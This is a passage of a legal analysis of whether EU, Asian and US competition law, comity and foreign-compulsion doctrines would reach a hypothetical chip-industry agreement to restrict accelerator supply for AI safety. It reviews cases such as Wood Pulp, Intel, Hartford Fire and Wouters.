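EU law has two tests, and the European Commission needs to satisfy only one of them. The implementation test comes from the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988. Pulp producers in Finland, Canada, the United States and other countries had no factories in what was then the European Community but, according to Competition Policy International's summary, coordinated prices on sales made directly into it. The Court of Justice held that jurisdiction depends on where firms carry out an agreement, not where they make it, and that selling to European customers counts as carrying it out, whether or not the sales go through a local subsidiary or agent. Some of the American producers belonged to an export cartel that was exempt under US law, but the exemption did not put them outside the Community's law. Being subject to that law did not mean the producers had broken it, and five years later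 the court annulled most of the findings for lack of proof that they had colluded.

The implementation test fits price fixing better than it fits the sample agreement. A firm that refuses to supply European buyers makes no sales in Europe, so it is hard to argue that the firm has implemented anything there.

The qualified effects test fills this gap. The EU's General Court first used it in *Gencor* (1999), after the Commission prohibited two companies from merging their platinum mines in South Africa. The merger would have left two groups in control of most of the world's platinum. The court upheld the Commission's power to prohibit it because the merger would foreseeably have had an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The law firm Steptoe's *To Infinity and Beyond* explains that it was unclear whether the test also applied outside merger control until the Court of Justice adopted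 it in the Intel case.

Intel's case is the closest precedent for the sample agreement. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut AMD out of the market for computer processors, partly through deals with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo in 2006 and 2007. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Let's talk antitrust* describes the processors as made in Taiwan by Intel, an American company, and sold to Lenovo outside Europe. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over such sales, and that in any case they involved too few computers to have a substantial effect in Europe.

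The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). It held that considering the deals' probable effects was enough. Because the Lenovo deals were part of a wider strategy to keep laptops with AMD processors off the market, in Europe as elsewhere, the judges assessed the effect of the whole strategy. Otherwise, a company could split its conduct into pieces that each escaped EU law. The Commission later lost the part of the case about Intel's rebates because of flaws in its economic analysis, not because it lacked jurisdiction.

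The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this approach in February 2026, when it ruled on an air freight cartel in thirteen judgments, by the law firm Slaughter and May's count. Airlines had fixed charges on cargo flown into Europe from other countries, a service that customers often buy in the country of departure. The court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction and restated both tests. It also rejected Air Canada's argument that the Commission should have to prove actual harm in Europe, according to Mondaq's *Air Canada v Commission*.

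Once EU law applies, the Commission calculates the fine from the firm's sales in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. InnoLux, a Taiwanese member of the panel cartel, sold some panels directly to European customers. It built others into finished products at its own factories outside Europe, then sold those products in Europe. The Commission counted both kinds of sale, but for finished products it counted only the value of the panels inside them.

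InnoLux objected that this stretched EU law to transactions inside a company in Asia. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. According to its press release, *The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux* (2015), the direct sales of panels already gave the Commission jurisdiction, and the finished products only helped to measure how serious the infringement was. A company that makes both panels and televisions gains from a panel cartel either by charging more for its televisions or by keeping its prices down and undercutting rivals who have to buy panels at the cartel price.

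When setting the fines, the Commission did not count panels that cartel members had sold to independent manufacturers outside Europe, even when those panels later arrived in European shops. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU judgment confirms potential of high cartel fines for vertically integrated* (2015) calls these "indirect sales". Chip firms sell mostly this way, so excluding such sales could greatly reduce their fines. They shouldn't rely on this completely, because in some cartels whose members agreed to stay out of Europe, the Commission has assigned each firm a notional share of European sales based on its share of the world market.

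Customers may still claim damages for indirect sales that were left out of a fine. *Indirectness of sales is no bar to iiyama's competition claim* (2018), from the London barristers at Brick Court Chambers, reports that the English Court of Appeal let the monitor maker iiyama continue a claim against Samsung, Philips and LG over screens first sold outside Europe at inflated prices. The court decided only that iiyama had a real prospect of success, but Motorola's claim over its 42% did not get that far.

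### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's Supreme Court ruled in December 2017 in a case with facts similar to Motorola's. Makers of television tubes, including a Malaysian subsidiary of Samsung SDI, had met in Southeast Asia and agreed on minimum prices. They sold the tubes to factories in Southeast Asia that made televisions for Japanese brands, and no tube had to enter Japan. The Japan Fair Trade Commission still ordered the Malaysian company to pay about ¥1.4 billion.

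The judges held that the Antimonopoly Act covers a cartel made abroad if it harms the free competitive order of the Japanese economy. They found such harm because the parent companies in Japan had chosen the suppliers, negotiated the prices and told their overseas factories what to buy. Posner had rejected the same argument when Motorola made it. The cases are not exactly parallel, since Motorola wanted damages and the Japanese authority was imposing a penalty. But chip firms can infer that Japanese law may apply based on who decides on a purchase, while American damages claims depend on which company paid.

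Article 3 of South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act applies the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. Read literally, this would cover almost anything. In 2010 the Korea Fair Trade Commission acted against 21 airlines from 16 countries over fuel surcharges on cargo, imposing fines of about 120 billion won. Some of the foreign airlines appealed, and in 2014 the Korean Supreme Court ruled that the effect has to be direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, which is nearly the American wording. The court also made this test easier for the commission to meet by ruling that an agreement whose targets include the Korean market normally affects that market unless there are special circumstances.

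Taiwan's Fair Trade Act has no such clause. The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission relies instead on the effects of the conduct, with support from Taiwan's general law on administrative penalties, which treats an offence as domestic if either the act or its result occurs in Taiwan. In the leading example, from December 2015, the commission fined ten makers of capacitors, small components that store electric charge and are needed in nearly every circuit board, a total of about NT$5.8 billion. Almost all the firms were Japanese or Japanese-owned and had exchanged prices and plans mainly at meetings in Japan, but Taiwan's electronics manufacturers were among their most important customers.

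That decision shows that Taiwan will penalise foreign firms that harm Taiwanese buyers. It is little guide to how Taiwan would treat a Taiwanese firm that restricts supply to foreigners, which would be TSMC's position.

### The memory and panel cartels

Some of the companies in the sample agreement have faced cartel cases before. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* lists Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and Micron, today's three makers of high-bandwidth memory, among the members of a cartel in DRAM chips between 1998 and 2002. Samsung also took part in the panel cartel, alongside LG Display and four Taiwanese manufacturers. The table gives the main penalties.

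| Authority | Memory chips | Display panels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2004–2006: Samsung $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon $160 million, Elpida $84 million | 2008–2012: AU Optronics $500 million, LG Display $400 million, Chi Mei (later part of InnoLux) $220 million, five others $272 million |
| European Union | 2010: nine firms, €331 million | 2010: InnoLux €300 million (later €288 million), LG Display €215 million (later €210 million), three others €134 million |
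| South Korea | None known | 2011: Samsung, LG Display and the four Taiwanese firms, about 194 billion won |
| China | None known | 2013: the same six firms, 353 million yuan, including repayments to customers |

Four authorities therefore penalised one group of panel makers for one set of meetings, and none treated another's fine as a reason not to act. Firms cannot assume, however, that every authority with jurisdiction will use it. For memory chips, only the American and European authorities are known to have imposed fines. Taiwan is not known to have fined anyone over the panel meetings held there, although South Korea fined its two largest panel makers in 2011.

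Samsung avoided the European fine for panels by reporting the cartel, and Micron avoided the fine for memory in the same way. Most competition authorities offer such immunity to the first member that confesses. This makes any agreement of doubtful legality less stable, since a worried member can protect itself by reporting the others. Samsung and SK Hynix have an additional reason to worry, because the Commission increases fines for repeat offenders and could treat the memory decision as a previous offence.

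These were secret cartels with no purpose except profit, so they are weak evidence of how an authority would react to a published safety agreement. They are much better evidence on jurisdiction, which does not depend on motive. The OECD found no completed enforcement case directly concerning the AI infrastructure supply chain, so any case against the sample agreement would have to build on these older ones.

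### One server sold to Germany

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia accelerator on a machine from ASML and packages it with memory from SK Hynix. Nvidia sells the accelerator to an independent server maker in Taiwan, which builds it into a server and sells the server to a data centre in Frankfurt. No party to the sample agreement has sold anything to the German buyer.

The answers in the table concern only whether each law applies. Whether the agreement would then be lawful is a separate matter.

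| Law | Ceiling on output (term D) | Refusal to supply the German buyer (term C) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Almost certainly applies | Probably applies |
| Taiwan | Very probably applies | Uncertain |
| South Korea | Probably applies | Doubtful |
| Japan | Probably applies | Doubtful |
| United States | Applies, but not because of this server | Probably does not apply |

The ceiling comes under the EU's qualified effects test. The parties know that European data centres buy accelerators, so a shortage there is foreseeable. It would also be substantial, because accelerators make up much of the cost of a server. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a server with eight of them contains about $250,000 worth of accelerators. If that server sells for $350,000, a 20% rise in the price of accelerators adds $50,000, or 14%. By comparison, in Posner's example in the *Motorola* case,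 a cartel that raises the price of a $10 phone component by 20% adds only 1.3% to the price of a $150 phone.

The firms would have to argue over whether the effect is immediate, because an independent company is between them and Frankfurt. Intel cited an earlier General Court remark that the link to Europe is too weak when a component is first sold to an unrelated buyer outside Europe. The Court of Justice still found jurisdiction over the Lenovo deals, though it relied heavily on Intel's wider strategy against AMD. A worldwide ceiling looks like a similar strategy, since it has to include Europe to work.

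Officials could easily search ASML's Dutch offices, and the Commission and the Dutch and German authorities can all enforce Article 101. But ASML's location is not enough to bring a restriction under the article, which protects competition within the EU's own market. A restriction on machines shipped to Taiwan must also affect that market in some way. Here it would, by reducing the supply of accelerators made with those machines.

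Under the refusal to supply (term C), Nvidia has to stop the server maker from passing accelerators on to the Frankfurt data centre if the data centre rejects the safety evaluation. The effect in Europe is foreseeable, because the parties know exactly whom they are cutting off and where. It is less clear that the effect is substantial. One data centre might be a tiny part of European demand, and if only a few buyers worldwide refused an evaluation, the firms could plausibly say that the effect was too small. The Commission would answer that the judges must assess the policy as a whole, including its effect on buyers who accept an evaluation only because they have no other source of chips. That argument would probably succeed, but no court has ruled on a case like it.

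Taiwan has a strong claim over the ceiling because the server maker is a Taiwanese buyer who gets fewer accelerators or pays more for them. If the server maker were in Malaysia, Taiwan's claim would depend on other Taiwanese customers. The refusal also has links to Taiwan, since TSMC acts there and a Taiwanese server maker loses an order, but the buyer shut out of the market is German. The capacitor decision does not settle whether those links are enough.

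Korean and Japanese companies also buy accelerators, so a worldwide ceiling affects both countries. The Korean Supreme Court's presumption would make that effect easy to establish in Korea. Neither country has an obvious interest in a German data centre that cannot get a server, even though Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron would carry out the agreement from their home countries. If a Japanese company owned the data centre and negotiated its purchases from Tokyo, however, the Japanese authority could argue from the ruling on television tubes that its law applies.

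The United States has the weakest connection to this server, which never goes there. Legally, the server is like the 57% of Motorola's panels that went into phones sold abroad. Even if a German subsidiary of Microsoft owned the data centre, under Posner's reasoning that subsidiary would have to sue in the German courts. American law applies to the ceiling because of the other accelerators that US buyers import from Taiwan, and the US government could prosecute on that basis. Removing American liability, as the Schiff-Banks bill would do for some agreements, would therefore change almost nothing for the Frankfurt buyer.

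That buyer could sue for damages in Germany. A 2014 EU directive gives indirect purchasers a right to compensation, so the data centre could claim whatever part of the overcharge the server maker had passed on to it. Proving the amount would take expert evidence and probably years. In the refusal case there would be no overcharge, and the data centre would have to show what it lost by going without the server.

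## Whether foreign authorities must respect a US exemption

If Congress exempted the ceiling on accelerators and the Frankfurt data centre sued over it anyway, Nvidia's lawyers would ask the German judge to respect the American decision. They would ask the same of the competition authorities in Brussels, Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo. None of them would have to agree, and on the existing cases they would probably refuse, because an exemption allows firms to restrict output but does not require them to. A government order to restrict output would give the firms a better argument, but only those firms that the government can command.

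### What comity asks for

The lawyers would be asking for comity, the practice by which one country's courts and agencies take account of another's laws and interests. The US Supreme Court gave the standard definition in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), a case about whether to honour a French judgment. The Court said comity is more than "mere courtesy and good will" but less than an absolute obligation. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* column on the case notes that this left unclear whether comity binds American courts and, if so, whether under international or domestic law.

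A duty under international law would be worth much more than comity. If a treaty or settled custom obliged the EU to honour American exemptions, Washington could claim a breach and demand a remedy, whereas it can only complain when a country declines to show comity. No general treaty obliges countries to recognise each other's antitrust exemptions. The closest thing to a customary duty applies when two states give someone contradictory orders. Under an influential American summary of the law from 1965, each state must then consider, in good faith, moderating its enforcement. Lawyers dispute whether this duty exists, and it would not oblige either state to actually moderate its enforcement.

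Competition authorities distinguish between negative and positive comity. Under negative comity, an authority drops or narrows a case because pursuing it would damage another country's important interests. Under positive comity, an authority acts against conduct on its own territory at another country's request. In 1997, for example, the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate whether European airlines were withholding data from Sabre, an American booking system that competed with their own. The Commission took up the case, and Air France eventually agreed to give Sabre equal terms.

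The chip firms want negative comity, but a US exemption would also weaken positive comity. If the European Commission asked the US Justice Department to stop Nvidia from limiting supplies to Europe, the department would normally have to reply that US law now allows Nvidia to do so. The Commission would then have more reason to act itself.

### The argument for holding back

Set out in steps, the firms' argument would run like this:

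1. The United States has a strong interest in preventing an AI catastrophe.
2. It has approved the agreement as a way of preventing one.
3. The other authorities belong to allies, which should give weight to important American policies.
4. Those authorities should therefore hold back.

The American interest is strong, but other countries share it. Europeans would suffer in the same catastrophe and would also pay more for accelerators under the ceiling. In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1977), the leading American case on comity in antitrust, the Ninth Circuit quoted former US Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach's warning that anything affecting American trade also affects other countries' trade, and may have far greater consequences for them. The shared danger gives the European Commission a reason to consider the safety benefits itself under EU law, but not to leave that judgment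 to Washington.

It is less clear that the United States would have approved the agreement. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, Congress would have approved a category of agreements without looking at this one, and no official has to decide that the ceiling is sensible. The Ninth Circuit warned in a footnote that a country may leave conduct legal without approving of it. A signed Justice Department statement supporting the ceiling would help, but the bill as drafted does not entitle the firms to one.

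Alliances have had little influence in past cases. In the late 1970s the American company Westinghouse sued an international uranium cartel that several governments had supported. Australia, Canada and Britain were among the governments that asked the federal appeals court in Chicago to show restraint, but in 1980 it let the case continue. The authorities are also not all allied with the United States in the same way. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have defence treaties with it, but Taiwan's treaty ended in 1980, and the European Commission enforces the law of the European Union, which is not itself a member of NATO.

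Comity restrains a country from interfering in another's affairs, which is a further problem for most of the chip firms. When the Korea Fair Trade Commission investigates Samsung, or the Dutch authority investigates ASML, it is regulating a local company's conduct at home, so an American statute gives it little reason to stop.

Even if all three premises held, they would show only that an authority may decline to bring a case. Authorities cannot pursue every case, and a letter from the US government might persuade one to pursue others instead. A court has less freedom, because a private claimant with a valid case is ordinarily entitled to a judgment.

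### Why permission was not enough in *Wood Pulp*

American exporters made this argument in Europe and lost in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the European Court of Justice's *Wood Pulp* judgment, which also produced the implementation test. Several American producers belonged to an export association that sold no pulp itself but held meetings where its members could agree prices. A unanimous vote of those present also bound absent members. The arrangement was legal in the United States under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which gives antitrust immunity to associations engaged solely in export trade, as the casebook chapter *Jurisdiction over Export Conduct* explains.

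The association's members argued that Congress had recognised a national interest in promoting exports, and that Europe was interfering with that interest by punishing them. They relied on a supposed duty of moderation, under which two states that give a person contradictory orders must each use their powers with restraint.

The judges did not decide whether that duty exists, because they found no contradictory orders. The Webb-Pomerene Act "merely exempts" export cartels from American law and does not require anyone to form one, so a pulp company could obey both legal systems by setting its own prices.

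The judges added that the Commission had consulted the American authorities, which had raised no objection. Canadian producers also argued from comity, but the judges dismissed this in one sentence as another challenge to jurisdiction they had already upheld. They annulled the Commission's decision against the export association itself, but only because the association had played no role separate from its members'.

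A chip firm could point to two differences. The American government might well object this time, and the exemption would be fairer to other countries. The Webb-Pomerene Act protects cartels whose costs fall on foreigners but not associations that restrain trade inside the United States, whereas the Schiff-Banks bill would let firms impose costs on Americans too. Washington would therefore be asking other countries to accept a burden that it had accepted itself. This does not answer the judges' main point, which was that the exporters had a choice.

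The exemption has not reliably protected exporters outside Europe either. American exporters of soda ash, a raw material for glass, also had Webb-Pomerene protection, but South Africa's competition authority pursued them for years. In 2008 they admitted a breach and paid a penalty.

### Balancing interests and looking for a true conflict

The firms would have a better chance if authorities weighed the interests on each side, as *Timberlane* told American judges to do. Timberlane, an Oregon lumber business, alleged that Bank of America and others had conspired to keep it out of the Honduran export trade, partly by using Honduran court orders to shut down its mill. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that the effects test is incomplete because it ignores other nations' interests. The court listed seven factors for judges to weigh and called this approach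 the "jurisdictional rule of reason".

No European court has to follow this list, but the table shows how it would apply to the ceiling if the Commission were deciding whether to defer to the United States.

| Factor | The ceiling on output (term D) | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with foreign law or policy | The US permits the ceiling and may favour it, but does not require it | Acting, on balance |
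| Nationality and place of business | Three of the eight parties are American and one is Dutch | Neither |
| Power to secure compliance | ASML is in the EU, and the others have sales or operations there | Acting |
| Where the effects are greatest | US buyers take more accelerators than European ones | Deferring |
| Purpose to harm local trade | The stated purpose is safety | Deferring |
| Foreseeability of the effect | The parties know that Europe will get fewer accelerators | Acting |
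| Where the conduct takes place | Mostly Taiwan, with memory from South Korea | Not deferring to the US |

The result depends on how much weight each factor gets, which the judges did not specify. Even a sympathetic official would notice that Taiwan has a better claim to deference than the United States, because most of the restricted production is there. Kadish's *Comity and the International Application of the Sherman Act* argues that the method may be unworkable in practice and that it draws courts into politics. But the method can lead a court to defer to another country. When *Timberlane* went back to the trial court, the judge dismissed the case again in 1983, this time out of regard for Honduras.

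Ten years later, the US Supreme Court took a stricter line in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). American states accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of agreeing to withhold cover for certain kinds of liability. The reinsurers replied that Britain closely regulated their market and allowed what they had done. Justice Souter, writing for a five-to-four majority, limited dismissal on grounds of comity to "true conflicts", where foreign law requires what American law prohibits, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* column on the case. British law had not required the agreement, so the claims could go ahead.

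Justice Scalia would have dismissed the claims against the London firms. The law review article *Hartford Fire Ins. v. California* quotes his warning that the majority's approach would create needless conflict with other countries, "particularly our closest trading partners". In *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* (1995), Lowenfeld, a law professor who had helped draft a later version of the balancing test, also objected that redefining "conflict" does not solve the problem. Two governments can want incompatible things even when a company can satisfy the stricter one.

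That objection has force, but the US government is poorly placed to make it. According to Lowenfeld's article, the government argued in its *Hartford Fire* brief that US law should yield only when it directly conflicts with foreign law. A Commission lawyer could cite that brief if US officials asked the Commission to defer to a US exemption without such a conflict.

Comity still influences American courts. In the *Empagran* vitamin case, the Supreme Court relied partly on it when turning away buyers who had suffered their losses abroad. But that reasoning would not help Nvidia against the Frankfurt data centre, which would be suing in Germany for a loss it suffered there.

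### When a government gives an order

Under *Wood Pulp* and *Hartford Fire*, a firm needs to show that a government required its conduct. American courts call this the defence of foreign compulsion. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies refused to sell Venezuelan crude to an American refiner because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales. The judge held that this was a complete defence, since firms under such an order "have no choice but to obey".

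In three cases, US courts refused to protect companies whose conduct a foreign government had favoured or assisted but not required. In 1962 a federal court in New York ruled against a group of Swiss watchmakers whose agreements suited the Swiss government but were not required by Swiss law. In *Continental Ore* (1962), Canada had made one company its exclusive agent for buying vanadium, a metal used in steel. The Supreme Court gave the company no immunity for shutting out a rival, because no Canadian official had told it to. In *Sisal Sales* (1927), the defendants had persuaded Mexican officials to favour them, and the Court refused to protect a conspiracy just because one step in it used a foreign government.

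The US antitrust agencies' guidelines add that the firm must face severe penalties if it disobeys, and that the order must come from a government acting as a government, not as a trader. The firm must also normally be able to carry out the order entirely within that government's territory. Even then, the defence is not absolute, since *Timberlane* left open whether American courts might sometimes review conduct that a foreign government had compelled.

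Proving that an order existed can be the hardest part. In 2005 two American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C over an agreement to fix prices and limit exports. The makers admitted coordinating but said that Chinese law had required it, and China's commerce ministry told the court the same. The trial judge did not accept this, partly because the Chinese industry association had described the arrangement as voluntary. In 2013 a jury found for the buyers, and the award came to about $147 million after damages were tripled.

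The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2016 because it thought it had to accept the ministry's reading of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* page, the justices held that a court must give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but does not have to treat it as conclusive. A court should look at how clear and well supported the statement is, and whether it fits what the government has said elsewhere. In this case, China had told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it stopped managing vitamin C exports at the start of 2002.

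The Second Circuit reconsidered the case and dismissed it in 2021 by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Chinese law had required the firms to coordinate, so there was a true conflict, and that the other comity factors also favoured dismissal. *Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham University law journal, calls the ruling a grave precedent for American victims of foreign cartels. For the chip firms it is the most encouraging case so far, because the defendants won dismissal even though they had restricted both price and output. But the litigation took 16 years. A public order issued before the restriction began would be much better evidence than a ministry's letter written after the lawsuit began.

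### The European rule on compulsion

EU law reaches a similar result for a different reason. Article 101 prohibits agreements between firms, and a firm that only does what the law requires has not really agreed to anything. The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* (1997). Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, had complained about a French body with exclusive rights to a form of betting on horse races. The court held that the competition rules do not apply if national law requires the conduct or creates a legal framework that leaves no possibility of competing. The rules still apply if the law leaves some room for competition and the firms choose to restrict it.

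The *CIF* case of 2003 applied this rule to production quotas, so it is especially relevant to the ceiling. Italian law had set up a consortium of match makers and provided for dividing production among them. The Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside such a law if it conflicts with EU competition rules. The authority may not fine firms for past conduct that the law required. If the law only encouraged the conduct, the authority may fine them, treating the encouragement as a reason for leniency. Once the decision to set the law aside is final, firms that continue the conduct risk a fine.

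Both cases involved the laws of EU members. The Court of Justice has not squarely decided whether an order from Taiwan or the United States would count. In *Wood Pulp*, it did not need to say what happens when two states give contradictory orders.

The best argument for extending the rule to foreign orders is that it depends on the firm's lack of choice. TSMC would be as bound by a Taiwanese order as the match manufacturers in *CIF* were by an Italian one, and fining it for obeying seems equally unfair. But if the rule covered every foreign order, any government could authorise a cartel against European customers. The EU does not give its own members that power, since *CIF* requires authorities to set the offending law aside, and there seems little reason to give Taiwan more power over the European market than Italy has.

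A court could accommodate both arguments by treating foreign compulsion as a defence to fines for past conduct but not as permission to continue. The Commission has already shown some leniency of this sort in the air freight case, where some airlines said that governments outside Europe had required them to coordinate surcharges. The Commission did not excuse them, but in 2010 it reduced the carriers' fines by 15% because regulation of the industry had encouraged coordination.

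### The ceiling, permitted or ordered

If the ceiling were a voluntary agreement and Congress had widened the Schiff-Banks bill to cover chip production, the Commission could give almost the same answer as in *Wood Pulp*, since nothing in American law would stop the firms from making as many accelerators as they liked. The exemption might still lower a fine, because the Commission's guidelines list encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating factor and do not require those authorities to be European. A 15% reduction, for example, would save €150 million on a fine of €1 billion, but it would not reduce what the firms owed to customers who sued.

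Suppose Taiwan's government caps the number of accelerators TSMC can make each year, with heavy penalties for exceeding the cap. In an American court, TSMC would have a good defence for its Taiwanese factories. A loose precedent dates from 1981, when Japan limited car exports to the United States and the US Attorney General wrote to the Japanese ambassador that carmakers obeying such limits would properly count as compelled. Taiwan's lack of diplomatic recognition should not matter in the United States, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires American courts to apply laws about foreign countries to Taiwan as well. EU members do not recognise Taiwan either, and the EU has no equivalent statute. TSMC would have to argue there that the penalties leave it no choice, whatever the legal status of the government imposing them.

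The order would protect only what it required. If it fixed the total but let TSMC and Nvidia decide together which customers would get fewer chips, it would not protect their agreement on that division. An order that the firms had drafted and lobbied for could be compared to the conduct in *Sisal Sales*. Taiwan also cannot command Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML or Tokyo Electron in their home countries, so their promises under the ceiling would remain voluntary. The order might make those promises less necessary, since Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. But Samsung's foundry would then have a strong incentive to take the business that TSMC turned away, and if it held back at TSMC's request, the two would again be forming a cartel between competitors.

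If Taiwan ordered TSMC to limit production at its factories in Arizona or Dresden, it would be regulating factories in another country, which raises a sovereignty objection. Under the American guidelines, TSMC normally couldn't use the compulsion defence for limits at those factories. If the order left them out, TSMC could shift production to them, as far as their capacity allowed.

Other governments might object even to an order limited to Taiwan, because one government would be deciding how many accelerators the rest of the world could buy. They could respond through trade law rather than competition law. WTO rules restrict export quotas, and the United States, the EU and Japan won cases against China over its export limits on raw materials and rare earths. A complaint against Taiwan might fail, because a production cap is not an export quota and Taiwan could also invoke the national security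 exception. Even so, Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and on Europe and Japan for political support against China, so it would be unlikely to issue the order without asking them first.

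## How EU law would treat the agreement

EU authorities do not have to defer to a US exemption, so the sample agreement would have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The same test would apply to ASML and to any foreign party whose promises affect the European market.

An authority or court would first ask whether the firms had made an agreement, then whether it restricted competition, and finally whether the firms could justify the restriction. The first step is easy because the firms would have signed a document. ASML could break Article 101 by joining an agreement that restricts competition in accelerators, even though it makes none. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a firm can break Article 101 by helping others to restrict competition in a market where it does no business. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had organised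 meetings for a cartel of plastic-additive makers without selling any additives itself.

At the second step, EU law distinguishes restrictions by object from restrictions by effect. A restriction by object is harmful enough by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. For a restriction by effect, the authority must show that competition is weaker than it would be without the agreement. The distinction resembles the American one between per se offences and the rule of reason, except that a firm can still try to justify a restriction by object.

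| Term | Likely classification | Prospect of lawfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A: warnings about suspicious orders | By effect at most, if an independent body filters the reports | Good |
| B: common location check | By effect at most | Good, if rival chipmakers can take part |
| C: refusal to supply | Probably by object | Poor as drafted, better with a neutral evaluator |
| D: ceiling on output | By object | Very poor |

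### How the four terms divide

Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control production" among its examples of what it forbids, so the ceiling is a restriction by object on almost any reading. The closest case involved Ireland's main beef processors, which had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed. In 2002 they planned to cut it by a quarter, with the firms that stayed in business paying the firms that left. A government task force had recommended a scheme of this kind. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if the firms also have a legitimate aim, so the aim of rescuing the industry from a crisis did not change the plan's object. The processors could still argue for an exemption under Article 101(3), but they later dropped the claim.

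The refusal to supply faces an obstacle in a 2013 Court of Justice ruling on an agreement among three Slovak banks to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them for customers. One bank argued that Akcenta had no licence to operate in Slovakia. The Court held that this made no difference, because enforcing licensing law is a job for public authorities, not competitors. The chip firms would be in a weaker position than the banks in this respect, since a buyer who rejects the safety evaluation may not be breaking any law. Their position is stronger in another respect, because TSMC and SK Hynix would be turning away a customer rather than a rival. The two AI developers in the agreement are much closer to the banks' position, since the refused buyer could be a competitor of theirs, so taking them out of term C would help.

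In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice was more favourable to an arrangement similar to the warnings in term A. Spanish banks shared a register showing which borrowers had failed to repay their loans. The Court found that the register did not have the object of restricting competition. The register was also unlikely to have that effect, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which bank had made a loan, and all lenders could use it on equal terms. An independent body could meet the last two conditions for the chip firms by hiding who sent each warning and admitting every supplier. The first condition cannot be met, because three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory. A court would therefore look closely at the effects, and the body would have to remove exact quantities as well as prices. If Samsung and SK Hynix sent each other raw order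 data, the Commission could treat the exchange as a restriction by object.

The closest official guidance on the common location check is in the Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. Under the chapter on standards, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Term B fails the third condition because the firms promise to fit the feature to every chip. This does not in itself make the promise illegal, but an authority would have to examine its effects, above all whether AMD could fit the feature as easily as Nvidia.

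The guidelines' chapter on sustainability is more permissive because it lets participants bind themselves to a standard. Among other conditions, the standard must either cause no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20% of any market it affects. The chip firms' shares are far above 20%, but a location check that cost $100 would add only about 0.3% to the price of a $31,000 accelerator. It is less clear whether preventing an AI catastrophe counts as a sustainability objective. The Commission's examples include climate change, human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. These are broad enough that a lawyer could argue for including AI safety, but the guidelines do not mention it.

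### The public-interest exception and its narrowing

The Court of Justice has sometimes let private bodies restrict competition for a public purpose without making them satisfy Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden its members to form partnerships with accountants. The rule limited the services that clients could buy, but the court found no infringement, because the bar could reasonably believe that lawyers needed the rule to stay independent and keep their clients' secrets. *Meca-Medina* (2006) applied the same reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers who had failed a drug test argued that doping bans restricted competition, and the court held that such bans are inherent in fair sport unless they are excessive.

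Read broadly, these cases would let firms restrict competition whenever they had a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. The American engineers argued something close to this in *Professional Engineers* and lost. But on 21 December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the exception in three sports cases, on football's proposed Super League, penalties for speed skaters who entered unauthorised events, and quotas for home-grown footballers. The court held that the exception does not apply to restrictions by object, which must meet the conditions of Article 101(3) instead. A month later it applied this rule to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar. The firms therefore cannot rely on the exception for the ceiling, or for the refusal to supply if a court classes that as a restriction by object too.

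The Super League judgment suggests a way to redraft the refusal. The court objected that UEFA and FIFA, football's governing bodies, ran their own competitions and could veto a rival one without clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. If an independent evaluator judged every buyer by published criteria, tested the two developers in the agreement in the same way, and gave rejected buyers an appeal, Term C would look less like a boycott. A court might then class it as a restriction by effect, so the exception could apply again. The firms would still have to show that they are the sort of body that may use the exception. *Wouters* and the later cases concern organisations that regulate a profession or a sport, and it is not obvious that eight companies with a contract are such an organisation.

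EU judges have also been wary of companies that police product safety themselves. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to keep other firms' nails out of its tools, claiming that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the General Court held that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, and that a dominant company should not remove such products from the market on its own initiative. The case concerned abuse of dominance under Article 102.

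### Whether an avoided catastrophe counts as a benefit

The other route to lawfulness is Article 101(3), which lifts the ban from an agreement if the firms prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the firms could do without.
4. It does not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

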